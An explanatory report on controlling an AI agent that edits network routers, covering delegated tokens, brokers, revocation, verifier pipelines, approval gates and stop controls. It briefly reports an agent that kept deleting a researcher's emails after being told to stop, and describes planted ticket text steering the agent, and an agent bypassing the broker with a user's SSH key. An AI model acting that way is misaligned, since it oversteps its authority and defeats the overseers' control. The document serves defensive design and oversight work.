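The specifications are at very different stages. An individual draft has no formal backing from the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

| Specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange | IETF Proposed Standard, RFC 8693 |
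| Rich Authorization Requests | Published, RFC 9396 |
| DPoP | Published, RFC 9449 |
| Transaction Tokens | Draft 11, July 2026. The working group had reached consensus and planned to submit it for IETF approval in December 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for agents | Individual draft, May 2026, due to lapse on 23 November unless renewed |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Individual draft, May 2026, due to lapse on 4 November unless renewed |
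| SPIFFE | Published by an open-source project outside the IETF |
| WIMSE | Several protocols still in draft in July 2026 |
| MCP authorization rules | In force in the revision of 28 July 2026 |

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add the `act` field to Transaction Tokens. The main draft requires a field for the program that requested the token, but in the CHG-4127 case that would be the broker's front end, not netops-agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual draft, observes more broadly that the existing specifications provide the parts but no common way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. As a result, two products could both support delegation but be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

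### Four scopes for the same job

How much this helps depends on what the token allows. Suppose netops-agent makes the mistake from the failure case and sends an edit that replaces the access list on edge-1. Here is what would happen under four different scopes.

| What the token allows | What the failure could still do |
|---|---|
| Full administrator: any change on any device | Cut off management access to edge-1, then to edge-2. If the agent tries to repair the damage, it could go on to change core routers, user accounts or the AAA server |
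| Any change on any edge router | Cut off edge-1 and edge-2. Attempts at repair could damage other edge routers, but the agent can't reconfigure the core or the AAA server |
| Any change on edge-1 and edge-2 | Cut off both routers, and with them every service that depends on the two. The agent can't change any other device |
| One added access-list entry on edge-1 and edge-2, for 30 minutes | The broker refuses the replacement. The agent could still add the entry to the wrong list or in the wrong place |

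The first three scopes all permit the original outage. Narrowing the scope from every device to two routers limits how far the trouble can spread, which matters a great deal if the agent keeps trying things, but edge-1 is still lost. Only a limit on the kind of action prevents the mistake itself. The 30-minute limit doesn't prevent it, since the agent could send the bad edit in the first minute, but it does reduce what someone could do later with a stolen or forgotten token.

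A token that specifies the exact entry to add can still allow harm, because routers apply the first rule that matches. Suppose edge-1 already has a line that blocks 203.0.113.77, an infected machine at the partner firm. If the agent puts the new entry above that line, the infected machine can reach the server. The entry matches the token, so the broker would accept it unless the token or the broker's own rules also fixed its position.

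The narrow scope also makes repair harder. An agent whose token allows only additions can't remove what it added, so undoing the change requires a second token or a mechanism such as the confirmed commit, which can restore the old configuration without new authority.

A harder problem is knowing the right scope before the agent starts. CHG-4127 is an easy case because the ticket contains the routers and the rule, and lacks only the names of the lists. The agent could use a read-only token to find them and then request a second token for the edit. For a task like "find out why the partner's connection is slow and fix it", nobody can define the second token's scope in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists among its open questions how to set least privilege for an agent whose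 actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". South concedes that granting a flexible agent its authority beforehand conflicts with least privilege.

One answer is to let the agent request more permissions as it works, which is called step-up authorization in OAuth. The July revision of MCP supports this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision advises a harness to keep the permissions it requested earlier when it asks for new ones. This prevents the agent from losing access partway through a job, but an agent that steps up repeatedly may finish with a token that includes every permission it needed along the way, even those it no longer uses.

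If the model writes the token request, text planted in a ticket can influence the token's scope as well as the agent's commands. A company can avoid this by having the authorization server take the routers and the rule from the approved ticket and ignore anything broader in the agent's request. The check then depends on the security of the ticketing system, because anyone who can edit an approved ticket can change what the agent may do.

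### The broker

Edge-1, like much network equipment, can't read any of these tokens, because neither an SSH login nor TACACS+ has a place for a signed statement that netops-agent acts for Alice. A broker therefore has to sit between the token and the router. South describes a gateway that inspects a detailed token and exchanges it for the simple key or older credential that the system behind it accepts. For CHG-4127, such a broker would work in five steps.

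1. The harness sends the broker its token and the proposed edit for edge-1.
2. The broker checks the signature, audience and expiry, and the proof of possession if the company uses DPoP.
3. It compares the edit with the authorization details. This is the step that catches the failure case, because the token allows "add" and the edit contains a "replace".
4. It logs in to edge-1 with a credential that the agent never receives, and applies the edit.
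5. It records the token's details with the result, and returns the result to the harness.

In the third step, a broker that checks only the new rule could miss a "replace" higher up in the message, because NETCONF settings can inherit an operation. A safer broker would accept the list name and the rule as plain values instead of XML and build the edit itself, so the agent would have no way to request that the list be replaced.

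The arrangement moves risk to the broker. The broker's account on edge-1 must be able to do every job that any agent might legitimately request, so it has broad and lasting rights. The limit of one added entry exists only in the broker's code, so the router would accept a replacement list from the broker. An attacker who took over the broker would have access to every router it serves. The company has replaced many exposed credentials with one that it must guard very well. That is probably a good trade if the company has a competent security team, but a poor one if it neglects the broker after installing it.

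The router's log also becomes less specific about who made a change. With a shared login, edge-1 at least recorded "alice". Now it records the broker's account for every change by every agent, and only the broker's log links a change to Alice and netops-agent, so an investigator has to match the two logs. The broker could use a separate router account for each agent. The router's log would then identify the agent, though not Alice, and there would be more accounts to manage.

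None of this works if the agent can log in to the routers without going through the broker. If Alice's SSH key is still on the laptop where the harness runs, the model can call a shell tool and connect directly to edge-1. The company would have to run the agent somewhere without her keys, or set the routers to accept logins only from the broker and a few emergency machines.

### Why a token may outlive the decision to revoke it

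Suppose Alice's manager cancels CHG-4127 at 09:02, seven minutes after the authorization server issued the token, and marks the agent's access as revoked on that server. The broker normally checks the token's signature and expiry time itself, without consulting the server, which is fast and works even when the server is down. Both checks still succeed after the revocation, so the token remains usable for another 23 minutes.

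Cancelling Alice's own login doesn't help either. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old tokens and the new one. A company that wants to pass revocations along the chain has to build this itself. Transaction Tokens can extend the gap, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow one to outlast the token exchanged for it. If the broker's front end exchanged a token at 09:24 for an internal one that lasts five minutes, the later programs would accept the internal token until 09:29. An SSH session can last longer still if the broker checks the token only when it opens the session.

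South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems with long chains of delegation. Within one company, there are several ways to shorten the delay:

- **Shorter lifetimes.** A five-minute token leaves at most five minutes of exposure. The harness then has to renew it during longer jobs, and the server can refuse a renewal.
- **A check on every request.** The broker asks the authorization server whether the token is still good. This brings the delay close to zero, but changes stop whenever the server is unreachable, possibly in the middle of an outage.
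- **Pushed notices.** The server tells the broker about a revocation as it happens. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for this, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. DeCock reported in August 2026 that a companion document meant to make different products work together was in public review, with a vote due to end on 10 October.
- **A limit on uses.** South suggests that a credential could allow a fixed number of operations. CHG-4127 needs two edits, one for each router. After the second, the token would be worthless even with 20 minutes left to run.

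The limit on how many times a token can be used suits network changes particularly well, because a planned change usually has a known number of steps. The limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or on a message arriving in time.

Revocation stops the next request but doesn't restore the old access list on edge-1. The confirmed commit can help if the broker uses it for every change and checks for revocation before sending the confirmation. After the manager's decision at 09:02, the broker would then withhold confirmation of an edit made at 09:00, and edge-1 would restore the old list by 09:10.

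An agent whose token the company has revoked may keep its registration and request another one. South therefore wants a formal removal process that deletes the agent's identity centrally and tells every connected system to delete its entries for the agent. For netops-agent, those entries would include any router account that the broker uses on its behalf, which no token standard covers.

### Several users, several companies and overnight work

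South acknowledges the limits of the existing standards, which work well for an agent that uses tools inside one company while its user waits for the result. CHG-4127 fits this description almost perfectly, but much network administration does not.

The first difficulty arises when an agent serves a whole team, because OAuth assumes one human behind each token. In South's example, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a shared chat channel using the chief's permissions, and reveals salaries to people who aren't allowed to see them. Similarly, a junior engineer could ask in a network team's channel for a change that only Alice may make, and an agent holding Alice's delegated token could make it. A safe agent would do only what every person in the conversation is allowed to do, but South finds no widely used protocol for determining those shared permissions. The company could have the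 agent get a new token for the person making each request, as long as the harness can reliably identify that person.

Standards work on delegation between companies is further along. Suppose the partner firm also has to add a line to its firewall. It has no reason to trust a token from Alice's employer. Under a specification for identity chaining, her employer's authorization server issues a short-lived grant addressed to the partner's authorization server, which checks the grant and issues its own token. DeCock reported in August 2026 that the IETF's steering group had approved this specification after a final call for comments that ended on 11 May. The partner must still decide how far to trust what Alice's employer says about her and its agent. SPIFFE is of limited use here because the partner can't inspect the machine that netops-agent runs on.

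For network teams, the most serious limit is probably work that continues without the user. Engineers often schedule risky changes for the night, when traffic is low, so Alice might approve CHG-4127 at 4 p.m. for a 2 a.m. start. A 30-minute token would have expired by then. The harness could hold a refresh token and trade it for new access tokens while Alice is asleep, but that is a long-lived credential of the kind this design was supposed to eliminate. South proposes a durable identity for the agent, separate from Alice's session, and admits that it would be an attractive target for attackers. If the agent needs a decision during the night, the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication protocol can send a request to Alice's phone and let the agent carry on with other work until she answers. However, she may not examine the request properly if it wakes her at 2 a.m.

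A scheduler could avoid some of this by storing the approved change and requesting a token only when the window opens, so no usable credential would exist before then. But the scheduler would need the right to request tokens in Alice's name, and the company would have to trust it as much as the broker.

### The NIST project

The parts of this design exist, but NIST has not yet published a tested example of them working together for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to build one with commercial products in its laboratories and publish a practice guide based on the results. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose to link agents to specific users, control what the agents may do and trace each action to the agent that took it.

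The project is still at an early stage. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an announcement for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still calls the demonstration "planned". In November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis.

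Even a finished guide might not cover the router edge-1. Booth and colleagues suggest office work, security analysis and software development as possible uses for the demonstration. They list standards including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, but not TACACS+ or NETCONF. They invite other suggestions, so this could change. For now, a company that wants to give netops-agent a delegated token can use published standards for most of the path from Alice to the broker, but has to design its own last step to the router.

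## The agent proposes a change and a separate system applies it

A delegated token limits what netops-agent may change, but the agent still decides when the change goes live. Zhang and colleagues, in their August 2026 survey, would take that decision away from the agent. It would produce what they call a proposal artifact, such as a draft edit or a rollout plan, which others can inspect before it has any effect. People or an established approval process would keep commit authority, the power to approve a proposal for the live network. Existing controllers and management systems would then apply the change.

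### The case for withholding the commit

Careful network teams already work this way when people write the changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which engineers state what they want, prepare the change, check it against policy, deploy it in phases, then monitor the result and roll back if necessary. An agent can take over the preparation while the other steps stay the same.

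Zhang and colleagues derive four requirements from the operator's position:

1. The part of the system that generates proposals has no commit authority.
2. Proposals come in a form that software can check against schemas, policies, safety rules and reachability requirements.
3. Execution allows for controlled deployment, monitoring afterwards, and recovery if the outcome is not the expected one.
4. Records link each request to its inputs, the results of the checks, the actions taken and the observed outcome.

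The process also has to work across equipment from several manufacturers, and to fail safely when data is missing or the request is ambiguous.

Models have become much better at interpreting requests and drafting changes. Zhang and colleagues think this is little indication of whether a company can contain a bad change, and they conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving agents end-to-end authority over live networks. They don't rule out wider authority later, but a company would have to limit it to a stated scope and justify it again after an update to the model, its prompts or its workflows.

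The evidence for their own design is uneven, as they acknowledge. The best production reports cover assistants that diagnose faults and agents that run approved procedures. One of these, Meta's Confucius, has run in production for two years with more than 60 applications, and it checks a workflow before any step that may change the network. For systems in which a model writes objectives and a controller carries them out, the evidence is mostly benchmarks and prototypes. Three of the eight authors also work at Nokia Bell Labs, and Nokia sells the kind of controller that this design keeps in charge.

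### CHG-4127 through the pipeline

Suppose netops-agent drafts the edit that replaces the access list on edge-1. It can read both routers but has no credential to change either.

1. **Proposed edit.** The agent submits the edit with the ticket number and a description of the intended effect.
2. **Schema check.** The pipeline compares the edit with the router's YANG definitions. The edit passes, because "replace" is a legal operation and a list with one rule is a legal list.
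3. **Verifier.** A program computes how edge-1 would treat traffic under the new configuration and compares this with the present. It finds that edge-1 would drop SSH from the management network, so the pipeline sends the edit back with that result. The agent submits a corrected edit that adds one line, and this one passes.
4. **Human review.** A colleague of Alice's reads the corrected edit beside the ticket and the verifier's output, and approves it.
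5. **Confirmed commit.** The pipeline applies the edit to edge-1 through its own account, with the default ten-minute timer.
6. **Check afterwards.** The pipeline opens a fresh SSH session from the management network and tests whether the partner can reach the server. If both work, it confirms the commit and starts on edge-2.

Batfish, an open-source verifier, can do the work of step 3 with three queries. Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* sets them out for a similar job. Adapted to edge-1, with "edge-in" as the name of the access list, they look like this:

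```python
partner = HeaderConstraints(srcIps="203.0.113.0/24",
                            dstIps="198.51.100.20")

# 1. Does edge-1 already permit any of this traffic?
bf.q.searchFilters(headers=partner, nodes="edge-1", filters="edge-in",
                   action="permit").answer(snapshot="current")

# 2. Would the new list still deny any of it?
bf.q.searchFilters(headers=partner, nodes="edge-1", filters="edge-in",
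                   action="deny").answer(snapshot="candidate")

# 3. Would the new list treat any OTHER traffic differently?
bf.q.searchFilters(headers=partner, invertSearch=True,
                   nodes="edge-1", filters="edge-in").answer(
                   snapshot="candidate", reference_snapshot="current")
```

Each query covers every packet in its range, so an empty answer means that no matching packet exists, at least in Batfish's model of the router. The change passes if all three answers are empty.

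In Batfish's example, an engineer wants to let web traffic reach a block of 32 addresses but types a prefix that covers 64. The second query finds nothing wrong, since all the intended traffic gets through. The third returns a packet addressed to the first machine outside the intended block. The replacement list on edge-1 would produce similar results. It passes the second query because it lets the partner reach the server. Only the third reveals the effect on other traffic, by returning a packet that edge-1 permits now but would drop after the change. According to the guide, engineers typically stop once they have checked that the intended traffic gets through, and a company that did the same would approve the list that cuts off edge-1.

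### How the mistake could still get through

The verifier may check a different change from the one the pipeline sends. If someone gives it the old list with the agent's new line added, it will pass that list, and the pipeline may then send XML that contains the "replace". With NETCONF, the pipeline can avoid this by loading the edit into edge-1's candidate configuration, reading the whole candidate back, and giving that to the verifier. The verifier then checks the configuration the router would run.

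The human reviewer might notice the word "replace" too, but may well read the edit less closely after seeing that the verifier has passed it.

The verifier also doesn't check whether the description of the intended traffic is right. Suppose again that edge-1 has a line that blocks 203.0.113.77, the infected machine at the partner firm. If the agent puts the new rule above that line, the infected machine can reach the server, but the edit still passes because the second query finds no partner traffic blocked and the third looks only at other traffic. The correct edit, with the new rule below the block, fails the second query because the infected machine still can't reach the server. An agent that kept revising its draft until every query came back empty would therefore end up with the harmful version. To prevent this, someone has to leave the infected machine out of the description or add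 a standing rule that it may not reach anything.

The description, like the scope of a token, is safer if it comes from the approved ticket. If the agent writes it instead, an agent misled by a planted comment could widen both the rule and the query.

When several sessions share one candidate configuration, a commit publishes everything in it, including a colleague's half-finished edit. A lock prevents this, but Enns and colleagues intend locks to be short, so one can't cover a review that takes all afternoon. The router also discards any uncommitted edits when a lock ends. The pipeline therefore has to store the approved edit elsewhere, reload it when the change window opens, and repeat the verification in case somebody has changed the access list since.

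An approval can also lapse before the change is applied. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes that the system applying a change should check, when it commits the change, that a complete and current approval covers exactly that change. In tests with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, this check blocked 28 writes that the unmodified software carried out without authority. A more careful model would not have prevented those writes, because the software did not call the model again between the loss of authority and the write.

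If the replacement list got past all of this, the confirmed commit would undo it within ten minutes. Everyone who depends on edge-1 would still have a short outage, but the pipeline would not yet have started on edge-2.

### A typed request instead of a shell

A company can also rule out the mistake by limiting what the agent can request, for example by using a broker that accepts only a list name and a rule. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of the request matters. They ordered the interfaces between agents and networks by how far each one removes the agent from raw commands.

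| Level | What the agent works with | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | A raw shell on the device | Yes |
| A1 | Configuration commands through a wrapper that blocks other commands and can restore a snapshot | Yes |
| A1+ | The same, with a list of forbidden destructive commands | Yes |
| A2 | NETCONF and YANG | No |
| A3-T | A typed request for a service, which a transaction manager applies, validates and can roll back | Yes |
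| A3-R | Edits to a central record of the desired state, which software keeps the network in line with | No |
| A4 | A3-T and A3-R combined | No |

The tests ran on an emulated network of about 25 nodes that already carried many customers' services. The model, the prompt and the limit on steps stayed the same for each comparison. In the main task, the agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one on a customer's live network of 25 sites. It tried this from each of six starting states, once by shell and once by typed request. It succeeded all six times by typed request and failed all six times by shell, although it got about 85 percent of the connections right on each shell attempt.

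All six pairs favour the same interface, though six is a small sample. If the interface made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour the shell or the typed request, and the chance of all six agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.031, which is the p-value Bracciale and colleagues report. The result was less clear for a simpler task, setting up a new service. The agent succeeded in 4 of 20 runs at A0, 7 of 20 at A1 and 11 of 20 at A1+, and the margins of error overlap.

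The typed request took 3 steps and about 42,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Using the shell took about 375,000 tokens and reached the 40-step limit without succeeding, so it is unknown how many tokens a successful shell run would have taken.

The experiment supports requiring proposals in a form that software can check and having conventional software apply them. It doesn't test withholding the commit, because no person had to approve the typed request. The typed level also differed from the shell in several ways, including the transaction manager and the engineering that went into it, and Bracciale and colleagues say the pilot can't separate their effects. They expect typed requests to do worse on jobs that the designers did not foresee. For example, an agent that can only add rules to lists can't fix a fault in a routing protocol.

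No run at any level damaged another customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues credit this mainly to the network, which keeps each customer's routes in a separate table, so a bad change for one customer can't affect another's traffic. The agents also tended to abandon tasks they couldn't finish. The list of forbidden commands made no difference because there was no damage to prevent. The researchers expect damage where customers share something that the separate tables don't protect, such as a common set of firewall rules. The partner, the customers and the management network all depend on the access list on edge-1, which is shared in this way, so Alice's employer can conclude very little about CHG-4127 from the lack of damage in these runs.

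There were also few test runs. An agent that does damage in 14 percent of its runs, or about one in seven, still has about a 5 percent chance of doing none in 20 runs ((1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 clean runs can't exclude that rate. Only A0, A1 and A1+ had 20 runs. The typed request had six on the main task and four more with injected faults, and six clean runs can't exclude a rate of 39 percent. The rule of three, an approximation, puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so it would take about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Bracciale and colleagues set the standard for live networks at around one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to show.

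### An agent that can consult a verifier

In the CHG-4127 pipeline, the verifier sends its result back to the agent, which then tries again. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of feedback helps. It tested agents on 231 broken configurations from a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026). The largest network has 754 nodes, and the largest configuration has 200,000 lines. The faults alter less than 1 percent of the lines on average, yet some break half of the network's requirements. One type of fault puts a rule that denies everything at the top of an access list, which has nearly the same effect as netops-agent's mistake.

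An agent could list the routers, read their configurations, edit a working copy and, in some runs, use Batfish to check which requirements the copy met. Two scores are calculated from the total number of requirements that the agent fixed, left broken or newly broke. The fix score is the share it fixed, and the regression rate is the share it newly broke. If a fault breaks 90 requirements, and the agent restores 45 but breaks 10 others, the total is 100, so the fix score is 45 percent and the regression rate is 10 percent.

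These are the average scores for GPT-5 mini:

| Setup | Fix score | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent without verifier feedback | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with verifier feedback | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with feedback and the whole problem in its first prompt | 49.1% | 1.3% |

Feedback cut regressions by about 70 percent, but the agent also fixed less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that feedback made the model more cautious in its edits. The drop in fixes may be avoidable, because the same model with feedback reached its highest fix score when it was given the whole problem at the start. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved on both scores with feedback. Feedback also lowered GPT-5 mini's cost per task from 9.1 cents to 4.9, because without it the agent's tool calls returned mostly long configuration files.

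The test probably makes the verifier look more useful than it would be at most companies, because the agent could check its work against the same full list of requirements that the researchers used for scoring. Few companies have such a list for their own networks. The agent would also have missed any fault that Batfish doesn't model, and the scores wouldn't have reflected it.

In another respect, the test probably understates what a pipeline can do. The agents could submit a repair that had failed Batfish's checks, or submit one without running the checks. A pipeline with commit authority would reject any repair that broke a working requirement, so none of the regressions in the table would have reached the network. The pipeline would not have raised the fix score, however, and a network that was already down would stay down while the agent kept trying to repair it.

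Asadli and colleagues tested four models, none of which was among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores likely understate what current agents can repair. It is an open question whether a stronger model would gain as much from a verifier, since it might make fewer mistakes for the verifier to catch or make better use of the feedback.

### When the check itself fails

On 4 October 2021, a command sent during routine maintenance cut every connection in the network that joins Facebook's data centres. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* summarises the account from the company, now Meta. A management system had sent the command to check how much capacity was available. An audit tool should have stopped it but had a bug. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes to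 themselves. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, says the outage lasted about six hours.

The system had the structure that Zhang and colleagues recommend, in that one program issued a command and another checked it. Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told the magazine that every tool has bugs, so companies need redundancy for actions with such large consequences. He was judging from the public account, and Facebook did not say what the command or the bug was, so outsiders can't tell whether a second check would have helped. On edge-1, the confirmed commit supplies some of this redundancy because its timer runs on the router and works even if the verifier is wrong.

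Verifiers can be wrong without having a bug in the usual sense. Batfish, for instance, predicts a router's behaviour from a model of its software instead of running the software itself. According to Batfish's guide, readers can apply a change "with full confidence" once it has passed all three queries. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), who built the tool, are more careful in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*. They found that most errors came from situations that manufacturers don't document. For example, a configuration may send a neighbour's routes through a filter that nobody has defined, and the manual doesn't explain what the router will do. Brown and colleagues test such cases in an emulator, but this "does not guarantee that models match reality".

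The rules can be unclear. "These machines should reach those servers" might mean that every machine must reach every server, or only that each must reach one of them. A rule can also produce irrelevant alarms, for instance when the network correctly drops packets with forged source addresses. Brown and colleagues warn that a long list of such alarms can hide a real fault, and a reviewer with ten changes to approve is unlikely to read the whole list.

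Asadli and colleagues note that a static check, which looks only at configuration, can't diagnose temporary faults or performance faults. In the Rogers outage, routers crashed because they received too many routes. A program that computes where packets would go doesn't necessarily compute when a router will run out of capacity.

People who favour the pipeline reply that an incomplete check can still be useful. Brown and colleagues found that even a faulty model can reveal serious errors. The check can also catch errors that the confirmed commit misses. Batfish's third query, for example, would catch a list that kept the management line but dropped the rules for forty customers. The confirmed commit's timer, in turn, protects against a lockout that the verifier's model failed to predict.

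Another reply is to fit the checks to the change. *Aether* (2026) describes a system in which agents read the purpose of a change and assemble a plan to verify it. The plan can combine tools, for example to test both reachability and effects on performance. This could find problems that a fixed set of checks would miss. But if a model misunderstands the ticket when it writes the edit, the same model or a similar one may misunderstand it again when it writes the plan. A few standing rules written by people, such as one that the management network can always open an SSH session to every router, would not depend on a model's reading of the ticket.

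### Delay during an outage

Each stage of the pipeline takes time, which a company may not have during an outage. Human review is usually slower than the software, particularly in the middle of the night. Brown and colleagues report that Batfish analyses networks with thousands of nodes in minutes.

Zhang and colleagues would leave reactions that must happen within a fraction of a second to conventional controllers, whose timing engineers can predict, and give language models the slower work of interpreting requests, reading logs and coordinating procedures. In that slower work, waiting for approval may be a small part of the total time. Rogers needed about 14 hours just to find the cause of its outage, and an agent can search for a cause just as fast without commit authority.

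A company can also approve some repairs in advance. The obvious one is going back to the last configuration that passed every check and ran without trouble, which the pipeline could do without waking anyone. This works less well if other changes have gone live since, because undoing one change may break another. Advance approval doesn't help when the repair is new. If the agent drafts a plausible fix for an unfamiliar fault while the only qualified reviewer is asleep, the fix has to wait until the reviewer is awake and has heard an explanation of the problem. Supporters of the design accept this delay because a wrong fix can make an outage worse.

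### Emergency access

The pipeline may depend on the network that has failed. During the 2021 outage, Facebook's staff could not log in to internal tools, and engineers reportedly could not get into the data centres to make repairs. A company therefore needs a way to reach edge-1 that uses neither the production network nor the pipeline, such as a separate line to the router's console port and an account stored on the router. Anyone who connects this way skips the verifier, the review and perhaps the confirmed commit.

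As with Alice's SSH key, the company must make this route unavailable from any machine that runs the harness, or netops-agent will still have commit authority. A check close to the equipment is harder to bypass. Bilal and colleagues describe VeriFlow, which sits between the controller and the devices and blocks unsafe rules before they take effect. An engineer can still bypass VeriFlow through the console port, which is designed to give direct access to the device.

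A manual repair can also conflict with the automation. Suppose the company keeps a central record of how each router should be configured, with software that corrects any difference, as in level A3-R. When an engineer repairs edge-1 through the console, the software may undo the repair as soon as the connection returns, because it differs from the record. The engineer has to enter the repair in the record first or pause the corrections. Even without such software, the verifier will compare later proposals with an out-of-date configuration until somebody gives it the new one.

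Engineers may also start using the emergency account for ordinary work if the pipeline is slow enough to annoy them. A company can watch for this by comparing the number of emergency logins with the number of emergencies.

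## The agent acts without approval of each command

When a person has to approve every change, the agent can work only as fast as that person reads. People who favour unattended operation think approval adds too little safety to justify the delay, because someone who sees hundreds of requests soon stops reading them. They would let netops-agent carry out CHG-4127 from start to finish within limits the company sets beforehand. A person would intervene only at unusual or dangerous steps, and the company would still be able to stop the agent and undo its work.

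### The case for unattended operation

Telecom operators were working towards this before language models could do much of it. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from an industry association, grades the autonomy of networks from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring, while people do the rest by hand |
| 1 | Runs a specific, repetitive subtask that people have configured |
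| 2 | Monitors and corrects certain equipment under fixed rules |
| 3 | Senses changes and adjusts itself in some parts of the network, under policies that people can reprogram |
| 4 | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Does all this for every service, including in partners' networks |

At level 3, networks still rely on human oversight, while TM Forum describes level 4 as "true autonomous decision-making". An operator earns the level 4 rating for a single job rather than its whole network. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) gives the example of Australia's NBN Co, whose system deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause, carries out a fix and can roll it back, with no human in the "standard operational flow". By June 2026, 17 operators had a total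 of 40 level 4 validations. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had stopped using people to review exceptions.

An agent that acts without waiting for approval can fix some faults sooner. One example is a network loop, in which switches pass the same traffic around repeatedly until it disrupts everything else. HPE's *Self-Driving Marvis Actions* explains how Marvis, the company's network assistant, can shut the port responsible "without any user involvement". If approval were required, the disruption would continue until an engineer woke up and gave it. Zhang and colleagues would leave reactions within a fraction of a second to conventional controllers, so speed is a reason to let a language model act alone mainly when minutes matter.

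Marvis chooses from a short list of fixes, and customers have to switch on the one that shuts looped ports. Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud can run any action available through Azure's command line, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

Supporters also doubt that constant approval protects anyone. NIST calls the problem consent fatigue, though it doesn't propose to remove people altogether. It compares an agent that asks for approval too often to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. An operator who has learned to click "allow" to keep the work moving may also allow a harmful request. Approval is partly meant to provide evidence that the operator agreed to the action, but a click made out of habit is poor evidence of that.

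Tired users may also remove the check themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. Others allowed every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 prompts that told the user too little.

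### Sorting actions by risk

A company can still block some of an unattended agent's actions or hold them for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The gate blocks the most dangerous actions outright, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. A company can reduce interruptions further by adding an automatic policy check for routine changes.

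Here is how such a gate might sort six NETCONF commands for CHG-4127, if edits go into the candidate configuration first.

| Command | What could go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `get-config` to read the access list on edge-1 | Nothing on the network changes | Run and log |
| `edit-config` to merge the new rule into the candidate | Little, if the agent holds the lock, so that nobody else commits the draft | Run and log |
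| `commit` with an undo timer, where the only difference is the new rule | A fault could last up to ten minutes | Run if the rule and its position match the ticket |
| `commit` to confirm the change | A fault would become lasting | Run if a new SSH session works and the partner can reach the server |
| `commit` with an undo timer, where the candidate replaces the whole list | Edge-1 could lose management access and drop customers' traffic | Send to a person |
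| `edit-config` to remove the accounting server | Later commands would leave no central record, and nobody could recreate it | Refuse |

The gate can't distinguish these commands by name, because adding one line and cutting off edge-1 both use the same commit command. To tell them apart, the gate has to compare the candidate configuration with the running one and evaluate the difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call the general problem a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that looks permitted by itself completes something the user has forbidden.

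Claude Code uses a similar gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files freely and edit those in the current project, since a developer can review such edits through version control. A separate model, the classifier, judges all other actions, including shell commands. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong, or the output of tools, where an attacker could plant instructions.

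The exemption for project files suits programmers better than network engineers. Some companies keep router configurations in files that software applies automatically, so editing a file can change the network. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on operations tasks and found that 36.8 percent of its changes were file edits that never reached the classifier.

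### Stopping the agent

The company also needs a way to stop netops-agent partway through a job, and an instruction in the chat may not work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails although she had told it to "confirm before acting", and that continued after she told it to stop. A reliable stop control has to act on something outside the model, such as the harness, the broker or the router account.

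For CHG-4127, the control could block further tool calls and close the agent's session on edge-1. If the agent hasn't confirmed its commit, the router normally restores the old list when the session closes. If the agent has finished edge-1 but not started edge-2, the two routers differ, and someone has to decide whether to complete or reverse the change.

HPE handles a similar problem by letting a task already under way finish after a customer switches self-driving off. This makes sense for restarting a port, because stopping partway could leave the port down. But an engineer who sees an agent damaging edge-1 would want it to stop at once.

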